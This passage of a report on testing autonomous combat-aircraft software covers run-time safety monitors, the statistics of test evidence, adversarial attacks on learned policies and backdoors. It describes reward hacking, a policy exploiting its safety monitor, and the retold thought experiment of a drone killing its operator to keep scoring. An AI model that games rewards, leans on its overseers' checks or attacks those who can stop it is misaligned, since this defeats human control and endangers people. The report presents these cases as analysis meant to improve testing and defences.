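Here x_t is the predicted state of the aircraft after t seconds of the backup, and h is its margin from the nearest limit. The term h_b checks that the backup ends in a condition the aircraft can safely hold, such as a completed turn. If m is zero or more, the aircraft is in the safe set. The margin then determines the blend λ between the pilot's command and the backup:

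λ = e^(−β · max(0, m))

command = (1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · backup command

The constant β sets how late the correction comes. In an example with invented numbers, the margin is measured in seconds and β is 0.5. The pilot commands a roll towards the boundary at 60 degrees per second, and the backup commands 30 degrees per second the other way.

| Margin | λ | Resulting roll |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 0.05 | 56° per second towards the boundary |
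| 2 seconds | 0.37 | 27° per second towards it |
| 1 second | 0.61 | 5° per second towards it |
| None | 1.00 | 30° per second away from it |

At the edge of the safe set, the pilot's command has no effect, and the backup keeps the aircraft inside. This is the main step in the proof that the aircraft can't leave the safe set, whatever the pilot does. If the pilot turns away from the edge, the margin grows and λ falls, so control returns to the pilot automatically.

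### Fourteen tests on the X-62A

From 9 to 20 September 2024, the X-62A made five flights with Guardrails and completed 14 test points. A human pilot flew it and tried to break the limits.

One test set load limits of 0.2 and 4 g. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the measured load exceeded the upper limit by a fraction of a g, because Guardrails capped only the command and the aircraft's response was more complicated than the model. Another test set a floor of 18,700 feet (5,700 metres) and a ceiling of 22,700 feet (6,900 metres). The aircraft stayed between them, and λ stayed below 1, so the pilot always kept some control. But when the pilot kept pushing towards the floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as λ rose and fell.

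In the boundary test, Guardrails turned the aircraft parallel to the boundary and kept it there for about 25 seconds while the pilot tried to roll towards it. Later tests combined the boundary, the floor and the load limit, and one lasted ten minutes. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which none of the limits prevented. A slow aircraft cannot turn hard, so a monitor for combat would also have to protect speed. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wings meet the air.

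The results are good evidence that gradual correction works on a real fighter, since a pilot trying to break the limits is a more demanding test than one avoiding them. They are weaker evidence about AI, because no AI policy flew. A policy can change its commands many times a second, perhaps in patterns no pilot would try, which might make λ swing back and forth faster than it did near the floor. A policy trained without the monitor may also respond badly when the aircraft stops following its commands. The tests didn't measure how often Guardrails would interfere needlessly in an ordinary fight. It acted relatively far above the floor, and an aircraft in combat might have needed that height to escape.

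The proof applies to the real aircraft only where the model is accurate. The model treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind and changes in speed. If the real aircraft is too heavy to hold 2 g at its current height, it will sink or turn wider than predicted. The boundary also works only if the monitor has the aircraft's correct position. The reported drift for a navigation system that has lost GPS is typically 0.8 nautical miles per hour, and it can be worse. After half an hour the aircraft could be 740 metres from where the monitor places it, so the boundary would need at least that much extra margin.

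### Why a monitor can't tell whether a target is right

Instruments measure height, load and position, and an engineer can specify which values are dangerous. Nobody can write a similar formula for whether a track is hostile, because that depends on who is in the other aircraft and what they intend. The monitor usually has only the same track and label as the policy, so if the label is wrong, the monitor will make the same mistake as the policy.

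A monitor can still block a launch outside a permitted area, after an approval has expired, or against a track number other than the approved one. Holding fire gives it a simple backup before launch. These checks would stop some serious errors, but an approved shot at a misidentified airliner would pass them all. A second sensor that identifies targets independently would help more, though it would make its own mistakes.

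### When several aircraft must avoid each other

The ground stays where it is, but other aircraft move, so the safe set changes from moment to moment. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a monitor that kept one aircraft clear of both other aircraft and fixed boundaries. It makes the smallest change to the intended command that satisfies

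rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where h is again the margin. The rule lets the margin shrink, but only slowly when little of it is left. If α(h) is h divided by 5 seconds, an aircraft with 1,000 metres to spare may use it up at 200 metres per second, and one with 100 metres to spare at only 20.

The monitor worked in the simulations, including those with a detailed model of the aircraft. But the proof sets no limit on the size of the commands. Molnar and colleagues tuned the controller to keep the commands reasonable, but they say that capping them would remove the guarantee. Guardrails handles this by relying on a backup the aircraft can fly, but Singletary and colleagues leave collision avoidance between aircraft to future work.

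In a group, one aircraft's escape manoeuvre can endanger another. The number of pairs that could collide rises quickly with the size of the group, reaching 45 for ten aircraft. If two aircraft meet head-on and both turn towards the same side of the sky, they may still collide. Airliners avoid a similar problem by exchanging signals so that one climbs and the other descends.

The level turn would not suit a close formation if each aircraft chose its own direction. At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, the turn radius is almost five times the gap between two aircraft flying 500 metres apart. If both begin the same turn at the same moment, their velocities stay equal and the gap does not change. If one begins a second late, their relative positions shift by 400 metres by the end of the half-turn. A shared backup therefore needs accurate timing and a working link, or a rule that works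 without a link, such as flying at separate heights. Opponents won't follow the rule and may steer at an aircraft to make it dodge.

### How much a run of successes proves

Testers have to estimate the failure rate for everything the monitor can't check. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that such a run leaves plausible, called the *95% upper bound*:

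p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even if the 14 Guardrails tests are treated as independent trials, they are too few to rule out a failure rate of almost one in five, though the proof and the simulations are reasons to expect a lower rate. If tests within one flight tend to succeed or fail together because they share the same weather, fuel load and pilot, the number of independent trials is closer to five.

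One failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%, and testers would then need about 470 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%. Win rates also take many fights to measure. A policy that wins 60 of 100 independent fights could plausibly have a true win rate from 50% to 70%.

### Why combat trials count for less

Because software faults are rarely random, flying one scenario 300 times is closer to running a single trial than 300. For example, a program may fail every time the sun is behind the target and never otherwise. Three hundred morning flights could then all succeed, although 300 flights spread over the day would have exposed the fault.

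Tests can also leave out conditions that occur in real combat. Suppose a policy always fails when two opponents cross paths while its radar is being jammed, and these conditions occur in 5% of real fights. If the test range has no suitable jammer, the policy can pass any number of trials and still fail in one real fight in 20. Test opponents are usually pilots from the same air force, who follow safety rules and may not fight like the enemy.

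Testing a group takes even more flying. Four drones that fly together 75 times make 300 sorties but provide only 75 trials of the group. If all 75 succeed, the upper bound on the group's failure rate is 4%. To lower it to 1%, the air force would need 300 group flights, or 1,200 sorties, for one version of the software in one kind of fight.

By then, the software would probably have changed. An update can add a failure that the old version never had, so earlier successes count fully only if the update can't affect the behaviour they tested. Engineers can rarely be sure of that with a neural network, because retraining adjusts numbers throughout it. They could give the old trials less weight. If each of 300 successes counts as a quarter of a success, the total is 75 and the upper bound rises to 4%, but the choice of a quarter is a judgement. Keeping the monitor unchanged while the policy changes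 avoids some of this problem, because tests in which the monitor had to act still apply.

Hardware changes can also make earlier test results inadequate evidence. The US Navy wanted to use tests of a Boeing-owned prototype between June 2019 and December 2021 to support a production decision on its MQ-25 tanker drone. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, called the evidence inadequate because the later design had a different internal structure, fuel system, communications and network, and the prototype had flown with a different ground station. These differences were enough for that judgment, even without proof that they had made the aircraft worse.

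### How testers check a simulator against flights

Simulators can run thousands of fights overnight, but the results show the real failure rate only if the simulation resembles real flight. The Pentagon separates three steps: *verification* checks that the simulator does what its designers specified, *validation* checks that it matches reality closely enough for a particular use, and *accreditation* is an official's decision to accept it for that use.

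To check how accurately a simulator models flight, engineers can give it the commands from a real flight and compare the two paths. Varying wind and instrument errors normally cause some mismatch, so engineers have to decide beforehand how much is acceptable. They should also test the simulator on flights that were not used to adjust it, because it may reproduce the flights used to adjust it well but predict new ones badly.

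The mismatch can be useful in training. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2025) used flight data from a small model aircraft to estimate how far the forces in its simulator could be wrong and how fast the errors could change. It then trained one policy to follow a path while a second chose the most troublesome errors within those bounds. The resulting controller coped better with wrong forces than one trained with random errors. This is good evidence for deliberately searching for bad cases rather than relying on random errors to produce them. But the comparison was done in simulation, and path-following is much easier to check than combat.

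Before a policy flew on the X-62A in DARPA's dogfighting programme, teams tested it in software alone, then with the aircraft's hardware connected to the simulation. According to Search, the build-up took months of planning and involved dozens of organisations. Each stage catches different faults. For example, a program can choose good manoeuvres in the software test but send them too late when it runs on the aircraft's computer.

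Models of the opponent are harder to validate than models of the aircraft. Engineers can fly their own aircraft and measure it, but they usually have to infer an enemy missile's performance from intelligence. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* warns that rival powers are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can develop validated, detailed models of them. Recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. DOT&E also wants simulated ranges where developers can test autonomous systems with their real hardware and software under realistic conditions.

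Live tests can't simply replace the simulations. The office reports that realistic opposing fighters are in short supply and that modern weapons reach far beyond the available airspace. Testers used a simulator called the *Joint Simulation Environment* to test the F-35 against dense defences that, according to DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report*, nobody could have staged in the open air. This was probably the best way to test those conditions, but testers could not check the most demanding results directly against flights. They had to validate the parts of the simulation separately and rely on the simulator to combine them correctly.

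### Policies that satisfy the reward and defeat its purpose

Training teaches a policy to maximize its reward, which may not match what the designer intended, so a policy can work exactly as trained and still do the wrong thing. In a case OpenAI described in 2016, a boat-racing game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The software learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, yet it scored on average about 20% higher than human players.

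The path-following policies show a similar problem in flying. Marquis and colleagues observe that learned controllers often swing the controls from one extreme to the other. This can keep a simulated aircraft close to its path and earn a high reward, but on a real aircraft it wears out the motors that move the control surfaces and may also make it fly worse. The researchers added a penalty for rapid changes, which smooths the commands. This fix was simple because the designers knew what good control looks like, but it's harder to write down everything that would make a tactic unacceptable.

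Suppose a combat policy earns 1 point for a kill and loses 5 if its aircraft is shot down. If each outcome is equally likely in an even fight, fighting earns an average of −2 points and staying away earns 0, so the policy learns to avoid even fights. It would lose few aircraft in tests and could look very safe, but it would leave the area undefended. If the penalty were only half a point, the policy would instead accept fights it was likely to lose. To catch both faults, testers would need to measure both whether the area stayed defended and how many aircraft were lost.

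A policy that trains with a monitor may learn to use the emergency recovery as an ordinary manoeuvre. If it earns points for a steep dive and the monitor always pulls out in time, training gives it no incentive to pull out itself. Every such recovery is another chance for the monitor to fail. Penalising each intervention discourages this, but too large a penalty may keep the policy so far from the limits that it loses fights. Testers should count interventions as well as crashes, since a policy that never crashed may have relied on the monitor hundreds of times.

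### The "rogue drone" of 2023

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who headed AI test and operations for the US Air Force, told a London conference about a simulated drone that killed its operator. After news outlets reported the simulation as real, he said that he had misspoken and that it was a thought experiment the Air Force had never run. In the scenario, the drone earned points for destroying missile sites, and it killed the operator, who could forbid attacks, so that it could keep earning points. After training taught it not to do that, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's orders.

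The story is therefore not evidence that any military drone has behaved this way. Even as a thought experiment, it depends on details that most retellings left out. The policy would have to train in a simulation where it could attack the operator, and do so often enough to learn that this raised its score. The drone would also have to be free to fire without an order. If each shot needs a signed approval, and a separate program locks the weapon without one, a drone that kills the operator or destroys the tower can't score any more points.

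The story is still a fair warning about rewards. A policy that is rewarded for approved shots could learn which proposals a tired pilot tends to accept, and lean towards those instead of the most important targets. The lock would not prevent that, because every shot would have an approval. Developers could reduce the risk by basing the reward on whether the target was hostile, which the simulator can determine, rather than on whether the pilot agreed.

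### Faults that appear only in groups

Some failures can't occur in tests of one aircraft. Suppose each drone heads home when its fuel falls to 30%. One drone does this correctly every time. Four drones that took off together reach 30% at nearly the same moment and all leave the area, so the group fails at its task even though each drone followed its rule.

Small errors can also grow along a formation. Suppose each aircraft follows the one ahead and overcorrects slightly, so that a sideways movement of 10 metres by the leader becomes 12 metres in the next. The error would look harmless in a test with two aircraft, but in a line of ten the last aircraft would move about 52 metres (10 × 1.2⁹). Collision monitors can pass on a disturbance in the same way, if one aircraft dodges its neighbour and forces the next to dodge too.

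Testing every combination of aircraft conditions soon becomes impossible as a group grows. If each aircraft can be in one of ten conditions, such as low on fuel or out of contact, four aircraft have 10,000 combinations. Testers can cover every pair of conditions with far fewer runs, but some faults appear only when three or four conditions occur together. Testers therefore need to search for combinations that cause problems in the simulator, then use flights to check whether the worst problems also occur in real aircraft. They also need to test groups of different sizes, because success with two aircraft is weak evidence that ten will work.

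### The crashes of 2026

The YFQ-42A crashed in April 2026 because its weight and centre of gravity were miscalculated, not because of tactics. After a joint review with the Air Force, GA-ASI corrected the autopilot's software. A run-time assurance monitor that used the same faulty calculation could have predicted a recovery that the aircraft could not fly. The monitor needs its own estimate of weight and balance, for example from how the aircraft responds to its controls. Even a correct monitor has little height in which to recover the aircraft shortly after take-off.

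Colonel Helfrich described the crash as "failing forward", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026). The Air Force argues that it is better to take risks in testing than in operations. This is reasonable for an uncrewed aircraft if the tests find faults before the fleet is large. Knowing the cause also makes the repair more convincing than a count of later flights could. Thirty uneventful take-offs alone would leave an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate, whereas engineers can check the weight calculation directly, although such checks only work for faults they have already found.

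A second unmanned aircraft, Kratos's XQ-58A Valkyrie, crashed at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah on 4 August, according to MiGFlug's *The Robot Wingman Grows Landing Gear — and Crashes* (2026). Nobody was hurt. There is no official cause, so the crash can't be used to judge the aircraft's autonomy.

### What official auditors found

Independent testers might catch faults that a manufacturer or programme office missed, but there are now fewer of them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that staff cuts had reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee weapon tests. Staff told the auditors that they had more programmes to cover, some in fields they did not know well, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching the forces with undocumented shortcomings. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own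 oversight* (2026), one of the gaps in expertise was electronic warfare, which matters for aircraft that depend on radar and data links.

The office oversaw 173 programmes in fiscal 2025, down from 265 in fiscal 2024 and between 237 and 266 in earlier years. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, so the drop alone doesn't show that 92 weapons went unscrutinised. The office decided that others no longer needed oversight. The staff's account is more worrying, even though they had an interest in opposing the cuts, because it concerns programmes that remained on the list.

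DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) judged the testing adequate for 16 of 26 systems, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. Common shortcomings included unrealistic conditions, too little data, poor simulations, and test articles that differed from what the forces would receive. The office also rejected two test plans because the plans lacked the resources to validate the simulations. It found only four of 11 systems (36%) fully effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years, but 11 systems are too few to show that weapons have become worse.

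The report covers the year to September 2025 and has no chapter on CCAs, which is unsurprising because the YFQ-42A first flew only in August 2025. The public record for that year therefore contains no independent evaluation of how well CCAs would fight.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that some programmes had entered a fast track with technology that needed more time, and were delayed as a result. The Air Force is taking a related risk by ordering CCAs before it has chosen a main supplier for their mission autonomy. The risk is smaller than it would be with an engine because the Air Force can replace the software later, but each replacement requires a new round of testing.

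In a separate report on test policy, GAO recommended involving testers when a programme first plans its purchases, testing repeatedly as the design changes, and using *digital twins*, simulations that engineers keep matched to a real system. The Pentagon accepted seven of the 13 recommendations in full and five in part, and rejected one. Repeated testing suits software that changes every few weeks, but it needs more testers with AI experience. DOT&E says that measuring the risks of such systems will take expertise in software and data analysis.

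## How opponents can mislead or exploit the software

An opponent can defeat mission autonomy without having better aircraft. It can fly in a way that the policy handles badly, even though the policy's observations are all accurate. It can feed the sensors false information, for example with a decoy that looks like a fighter on radar. It can take control of one aircraft, or exploit a fault in one, so that the others act on bad messages from it. It can also tamper with the training data or the software before take-off. The most striking experiments involve odd behaviour by an opponent and come from games.

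### Poor players that beat strong policies

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested policies for simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had trained by self-play against old versions of its opponent for at least 680 million steps, and an ordinary blocker trained the same way beat it 47% of the time. The researchers then froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it for only 20 million steps. The new blocker won 86% of the time. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

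To find out why, the researchers replaced the blocker's position in the runner's input with a fixed value. The blinded runner beat the new blocker 99% of the time but did worse against the ordinary one. The new blocker had therefore been winning because of what the runner observed. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time, so unusual behavior alone doesn't explain the result.

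Freezing a policy makes it easier to attack. If blue's policy π never changes, red can treat blue as part of the environment:

P_red(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

Here a is red's action, b is blue's, and P gives the chance that situation s leads to s′. Red then has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which blue's behavior is a fixed part of the environment. Air forces still have a good reason to freeze policies. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then stop changing it, so that retraining can't add new faults.

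The attack had limits. In a sumo game, where a robot that falls loses at once, the attacker knelt instead. One victim fell over in 88% of its fights, but the attacker beat two others only 62% and 45% of the time, less often than ordinary opponents did. The attack also worked much less well between four-legged robots, where the attacker's body supplied 15 of the victim's inputs instead of 24. Both findings are mildly encouraging for air combat, because an aircraft that flies strangely may be shot down, and a radar track supplies only six numbers for position and velocity, although four opponents together supply 24.

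Even highly skilled software can be exploited. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest public program for the board game Go. Their attacking program lured KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captured it. The attacker was trained with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, though it lost to human amateurs. Human experts could learn the trick and use it without a computer, and it also worked against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and at least three other programs, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

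### Repairs that stop only the known attack

Training the victim against an attacker can protect it from that attacker but leave it vulnerable to new ones. When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against the blocker, the blocker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But a new blocker trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first had before the retraining, by tripping the runner up. A runner retrained only against the attacker also no longer played well against an ordinary opponent.

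Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences for Go programs.

| Defence | Result against the old attack | Result against new attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from board positions typical of the attack | Never lost | Lost 92% of games to a retrained attacker |
| Nine alternating rounds of training attacker and defender | Lost a few per cent of games | Lost 81% to one attacker at a moderate search setting, and 42% to another at a very high one |
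| A different type of neural network | Still vulnerable | Still vulnerable |

The attacker that won 92% of its games used only 8% as much computing as the defence. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, which a person can learn to avoid from a short explanation. The programs had apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general idea.

*Adversarial policies in Go* reports that defending against any single, unchanging attack was "quick and easy". An air force that noticed a trick in combat could therefore probably retrain its software to resist it, but this would help only until the enemy found another trick.

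### Measuring exploitability

*Exploitability* is how badly a fixed policy can be beaten by an opponent trained specifically against it. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *FightLadder*, define it for blue's policy μ as

exploitability(μ) = max_ν V(μ, ν) − V(μ\*, ν\*)

where V is red's expected reward and ν can be any red policy. The starred policies form a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair in which neither side can gain by changing its policy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, red's reward at equilibrium is zero. Suppose blue plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each. Red's best reply is always paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so blue's exploitability is 0.25. If blue plays each option a third of the time, its exploitability is zero.

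In a large game nobody can find red's best reply exactly, so researchers train an attacker, called an *exploiter*, and record how well it does. The result is only a lower bound on how much red can win, because a better exploiter might win more.

*FightLadder* measured how often exploiters beat policies playing on the left and right sides of the screen in the video game Street Fighter II. Exploiters would win about 50% of the time against an unexploitable policy.

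| How the policy was trained | Exploiter's win rate, left / right |
|---|---|
| Against the game's built-in opponent only | 99% / 99% |
| Two policies learning independently | 96% / 91% |
| The same, with one learning faster than the other | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 100% / 95% |
| Policy-space response oracles | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 94% / 94% |

League training, which DeepMind developed for AlphaStar, uses exploiters to find weaknesses in the main policy while it is still learning. It produced the highest-rated policy in the comparison, but a high rating against ordinary opponents gave little protection. A newly trained exploiter still beat that policy about 94% of the time. People also beat the trained policies fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as a defensive posture and well-timed low kicks. Longer training might have helped, since these runs were far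 smaller than AlphaStar's.

An enemy in the air may be able to exploit a group of drones even with incomplete information about them. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *SUB-PLAY*, tested this with teams of two or three simulated predators chasing faster prey, which played the attacker. They trained a separate prey policy for each number of predators in view and switched between the policies during the chase. The predators' performance fell to 52% of its normal level when the prey's observations dropped out at random, 56% when the prey could observe only within a limited range, and 59% when a forest hid part of the scene. The attack worked even when the prey received no information about the predators.

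Those percentages exaggerate the weakness, because "normal" meant chasing prey that followed a very simple rule. But in one setting, the predators caught prey trained by self-play in 92% of episodes and the attackers in only 58%. Predators that followed written rules caught the attackers slightly more often than they caught the simple prey, so the attackers had learned something specific to their victims.

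All of this evidence comes from games, and there is much less public evidence on air combat policies. Selmonaj and colleagues report that their final F-16 attack skill won 64% of its duels against the version from the previous training stage and lost 15%. This shows progress, but the older version had not trained to beat the newer one. Dantas and colleagues list self-play against adaptive opponents as future work. The closest example of exploitation in air combat may still be NASA's AML, which lost to a program whose developers had studied its habits. A modern test would freeze the finished policy, train several opponents to beat it from different starting points, and publish the best one's win rate. That opponent should also be tested against other policies, to check whether it found a flaw or simply flew better.

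### Varied opponents and mixed tactics

*Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys the method of the same name (PSRO), which builds up a varied collection of opponents. Each side starts with a few policies. The program simulates every pairing, works out the best mixture of policies for each side, trains a new policy for each side against the other's mixture, adds it to the collection and repeats.

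In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both sides start with only rock. The best reply is paper, so both add it. The best mixture of rock and paper is all paper, so both then add scissors, which beats it. The best mixture is now a third of each, and no new policy can beat it. In a finite game, PSRO eventually reaches an equilibrium if it keeps finding better replies, but in the worst case it has to collect every possible strategy first. With a limited budget, it may also adapt too closely to the few policies it has found.

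Li and colleagues used a similar idea for ACE-MAPPO, training against a growing collection of opponents, but the opponents they added were copies of the policy being trained. *Adversarial training* instead adds opponents trained to defeat the policy. Marquis and colleagues used a version for aircraft control in which the attacker stays fixed while the controller learns, and then the roles reverse. Training against a learned attacker has also made language models more robust, though *GPT-Red* (2026) calls robustness "far from solved".

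A group can also choose among several tactics at random, so that the enemy doesn't know which one to prepare for. Ma and colleagues gave the predators a set of policies to choose from. When the attackers had trained against the whole set, the defence reduced the attack's effect by less than 0.3%. When they had trained against only a third of it, the effect fell by an average of about 13% over 30 tests, though it rose in a few of them. Choosing at random therefore helps mainly if some tactics stay secret and have different weaknesses from the others.

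Teammates can still predict one another's random choices if they all carry the same secret random numbers. Capturing one aircraft would then reveal what the others will do, so the numbers should change for each mission.

### Whether an enemy can practise against the real policy

The best objection to these results is that a real enemy can't play millions of games against an air force's software. The attacker in the 2019 experiment trained for 20 million steps. At 0.4 seconds per decision, as in Sun and Tan's simulator, that would be 93 days of continuous combat, or more than 44,000 three-minute fights, which no enemy could get from real battles. But an enemy with a copy of the policy could run that much combat in the same simulator in about a day on one desktop processor, not counting the time to adjust the attacker's network.

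An enemy might get a copy of the software from a crashed aircraft. In 2011 Iran obtained a largely intact American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone. Encryption and automatic erasure would make the software harder to recover, but only if they still work after a crash. The attack on the Go program KataGo required only the ability to run the network on chosen positions, not access to its weights, so an enemy could find similar weaknesses using a locked computer that still produces actions.

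An enemy without a copy of the software can record how the aircraft behaves and train an imitation. Dantas and colleagues reproduced a demanding manoeuvre from recordings of 30 expert flights, even with part of the aircraft's state missing. Imitating one manoeuvre is much easier than imitating a policy in every situation, and an attacker trained on a poor imitation may learn to exploit flaws that the real policy doesn't have. But the Go attack worked against programs it had never trained on, so an enemy might be able to practise on its own policies if it trained them by similar methods. Human pilots could find a crude weakness in far fewer fights than a learning algorithm needs.

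Frequent updates make captured software and old recordings less useful to an opponent, but Ma and colleagues point out that months or years may pass between updates of a physical system, and every update needs new tests. An update can also fail to remove a weakness. KataGo's developers kept adding examples of the ring attack to its training, but Tseng and colleagues still trained an attacker that won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version at a very high search setting.

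Secrecy protects the software best at the start of a war, when the enemy has seen little of it. Each fight weakens that protection, so an air force would be unwise to rely on secrecy instead of testing how exploitable the software is.

### False sensor information

A policy with no weakness can still lose if its information is wrong. In the earlier example with three missiles and two targets, the best plan was to fire two missiles at target A. If A is a decoy, both are wasted. A false target can also draw the group out of position or cause it to reveal itself by transmitting.

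Laboratory attacks usually alter the policy's inputs directly. In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023), Zheng, Ma and colleagues trained an attacker to add small errors to the inputs of simulated robots. Performance fell by 34% to 54% in four tasks, even though the robots' training had included a leading defence against such attacks. Defences that stopped one form of the attack could fail against another. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks that alter the inputs only at selected moments.

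These experiments show how sensitive a policy can be, but they give the attacker unusual access. Gleave and colleagues object that an opponent normally can't edit another agent's inputs directly and has to change them by acting in the world. A decoy, for example, must produce a believable radar echo, and perhaps also the right heat and movement.

A group of drones can detect some deception by comparing readings from different sensors and aircraft. A decoy that resembles a fighter on radar may look wrong to an infrared sensor, and a false distance that fools one aircraft may not match a teammate's bearing. If two sensors err independently and a decoy fools each 20% of the time, it fools both only 4% of the time. But if each sensor recognises a real fighter 90% of the time, both recognise it only 81% of the time. Requiring both to agree therefore wastes fewer missiles on decoys but ignores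 more real attackers, and an enemy can exploit either a strict or a lenient rule.

### Compromised and faulty teammates

Aircraft tend to trust messages from their own side, so one compromised aircraft can do more harm than a decoy. It could report aircraft that don't exist or fail to report real ones. In an auction for targets, it could bid highest for every target and attack none, while the other aircraft leave those targets to it. A faulty aircraft could do the same by accident if it overestimated its chances of success.

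Encryption keeps outsiders from sending messages but doesn't help if a genuine teammate has been compromised and sends false ones. Comparing reports from several aircraft can help. If three aircraft place an enemy aircraft 80, 81 and 300 kilometres from the same point, the outlying report pulls the average up to about 154 kilometres, but the median is 81, in line with the two reports that agree. This method fails if only the compromised aircraft can detect the enemy, or if two of the three are compromised.

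A group may struggle to agree even when the facts are clear, because some members may tell different teammates different things. This is called the *Byzantine generals problem*. A 1982 proof shows that if one member may lie, a group needs at least four members to guarantee agreement. Digital signatures remove this limit by preventing a liar from altering the messages it passes on undetected, but they don't correct errors from a faulty sensor on an honest aircraft.

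Learned cooperation has a further weakness, because each policy may depend on what its teammates usually do. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in the computer game StarCraft II. They split a team into two groups at random and measured the link between them by *mutual information*:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

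H measures uncertainty, so the result is how much Y reveals about X when Z is known. The attack hid the observations that revealed most about the other group. It also sometimes replaced a unit's action with the one least connected to what the other group was doing.

Teams trained against other attacks often resisted those attacks but did much worse against this one. Teams trained against it coped better with a range of attacks and with missing teammates. In one eight-unit scenario, they won about 88% of their battles with one unit missing. Healthier units learned to move forward when a teammate was in danger.

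This is good evidence that a team should practise with broken cooperation. It doesn't show that the team could detect deceptive messages, because the attack hid information and changed actions but did not invent convincing reports. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes earlier work in which an attacker learned to manipulate an agent through communication alone.

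### Tampering before or during flight

Someone with access to the training process can build in a *backdoor*, which makes a policy behave normally until a particular signal appears. In one method Ma and colleagues describe, the attacker trains a normal policy and a harmful one, then trains a third to imitate both. The signal determines which of the two it follows. Other researchers have extended backdoors to cooperating teams.

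Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor. If the signal that activates it is a particular combination of 20 yes-or-no conditions, each as likely as not, a random test has about one chance in a million of producing it, and 3,000 such tests would find it only about 0.3% of the time. Researchers have developed methods that search for backdoors, but an air force also has to control who can change the training data, keep records of every version and check before flight that the aircraft carries the approved software. Those checks won't help if the approved version already contains the backdoor. A separate weapon lock, made and tested by other people, would prevent some of the damage.

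An attacker can also alter the control commands that the policy outputs. *ASGARD* (2026) tested a defence against this on small drones. After training with attacks on pitch alone, drones with the defence completed 77% of their missions under attacks on other controls, and 7% crashed. With an earlier defence, the figures were 49% and 35%. Such a defence helps keep a drone in the air, but it does not ensure that the drone attacks the right target.

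### When two autonomous groups meet

If both sides use autonomous groups, neither can test how the two programs will behave together, because each side keeps its software secret. Training a program against copies of itself doesn't fully replace such a test. For example, two copies may both learn to turn away at the same distance, and so avoid a collision that a different opponent would cause.

Rules that are sensible on their own can produce bad results when they interact. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs raised the price of a textbook about flies to more than $23 million on Amazon. One program kept its price slightly below its rival's, and the other set its price about 27% above. Suppose two air forces each tell their software to keep one more aircraft in a disputed area than the other side. Each has twelve aircraft and starts with two in the area, and they take turns responding,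 one minute apart. After eleven minutes, all 24 aircraft are in the area. A test against a fixed patrol of two would have missed this escalation, because the software would have kept only three aircraft there.

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, has warned of a "flash war", in which machines escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene. He compares this to stock-market "flash crashes", where automated trading drives prices down within minutes. Exchanges can halt trading and cancel some transactions afterwards, but no authority can halt both air forces or undo a missile hit.

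Requiring human approval for each shot would slow an exchange of fire but would not prevent the build-up before the first shot. An opponent could also provoke a reaction deliberately if it knew what makes the software treat an approach as an attack.

Losing an unmanned aircraft puts less pressure on a government to retaliate than losing a crewed one. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a strike in response, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would not be proportionate. But leaders had hours to make that decision. Such restraint does much less to prevent escalation if the software has already responded, or if governments take more risks because they expect to lose only machines.

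Opposing air forces could reduce the danger by agreeing on simple limits, such as minimum distances between aircraft, without revealing their software. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1972 on rules to prevent incidents between their ships and aircraft at sea.
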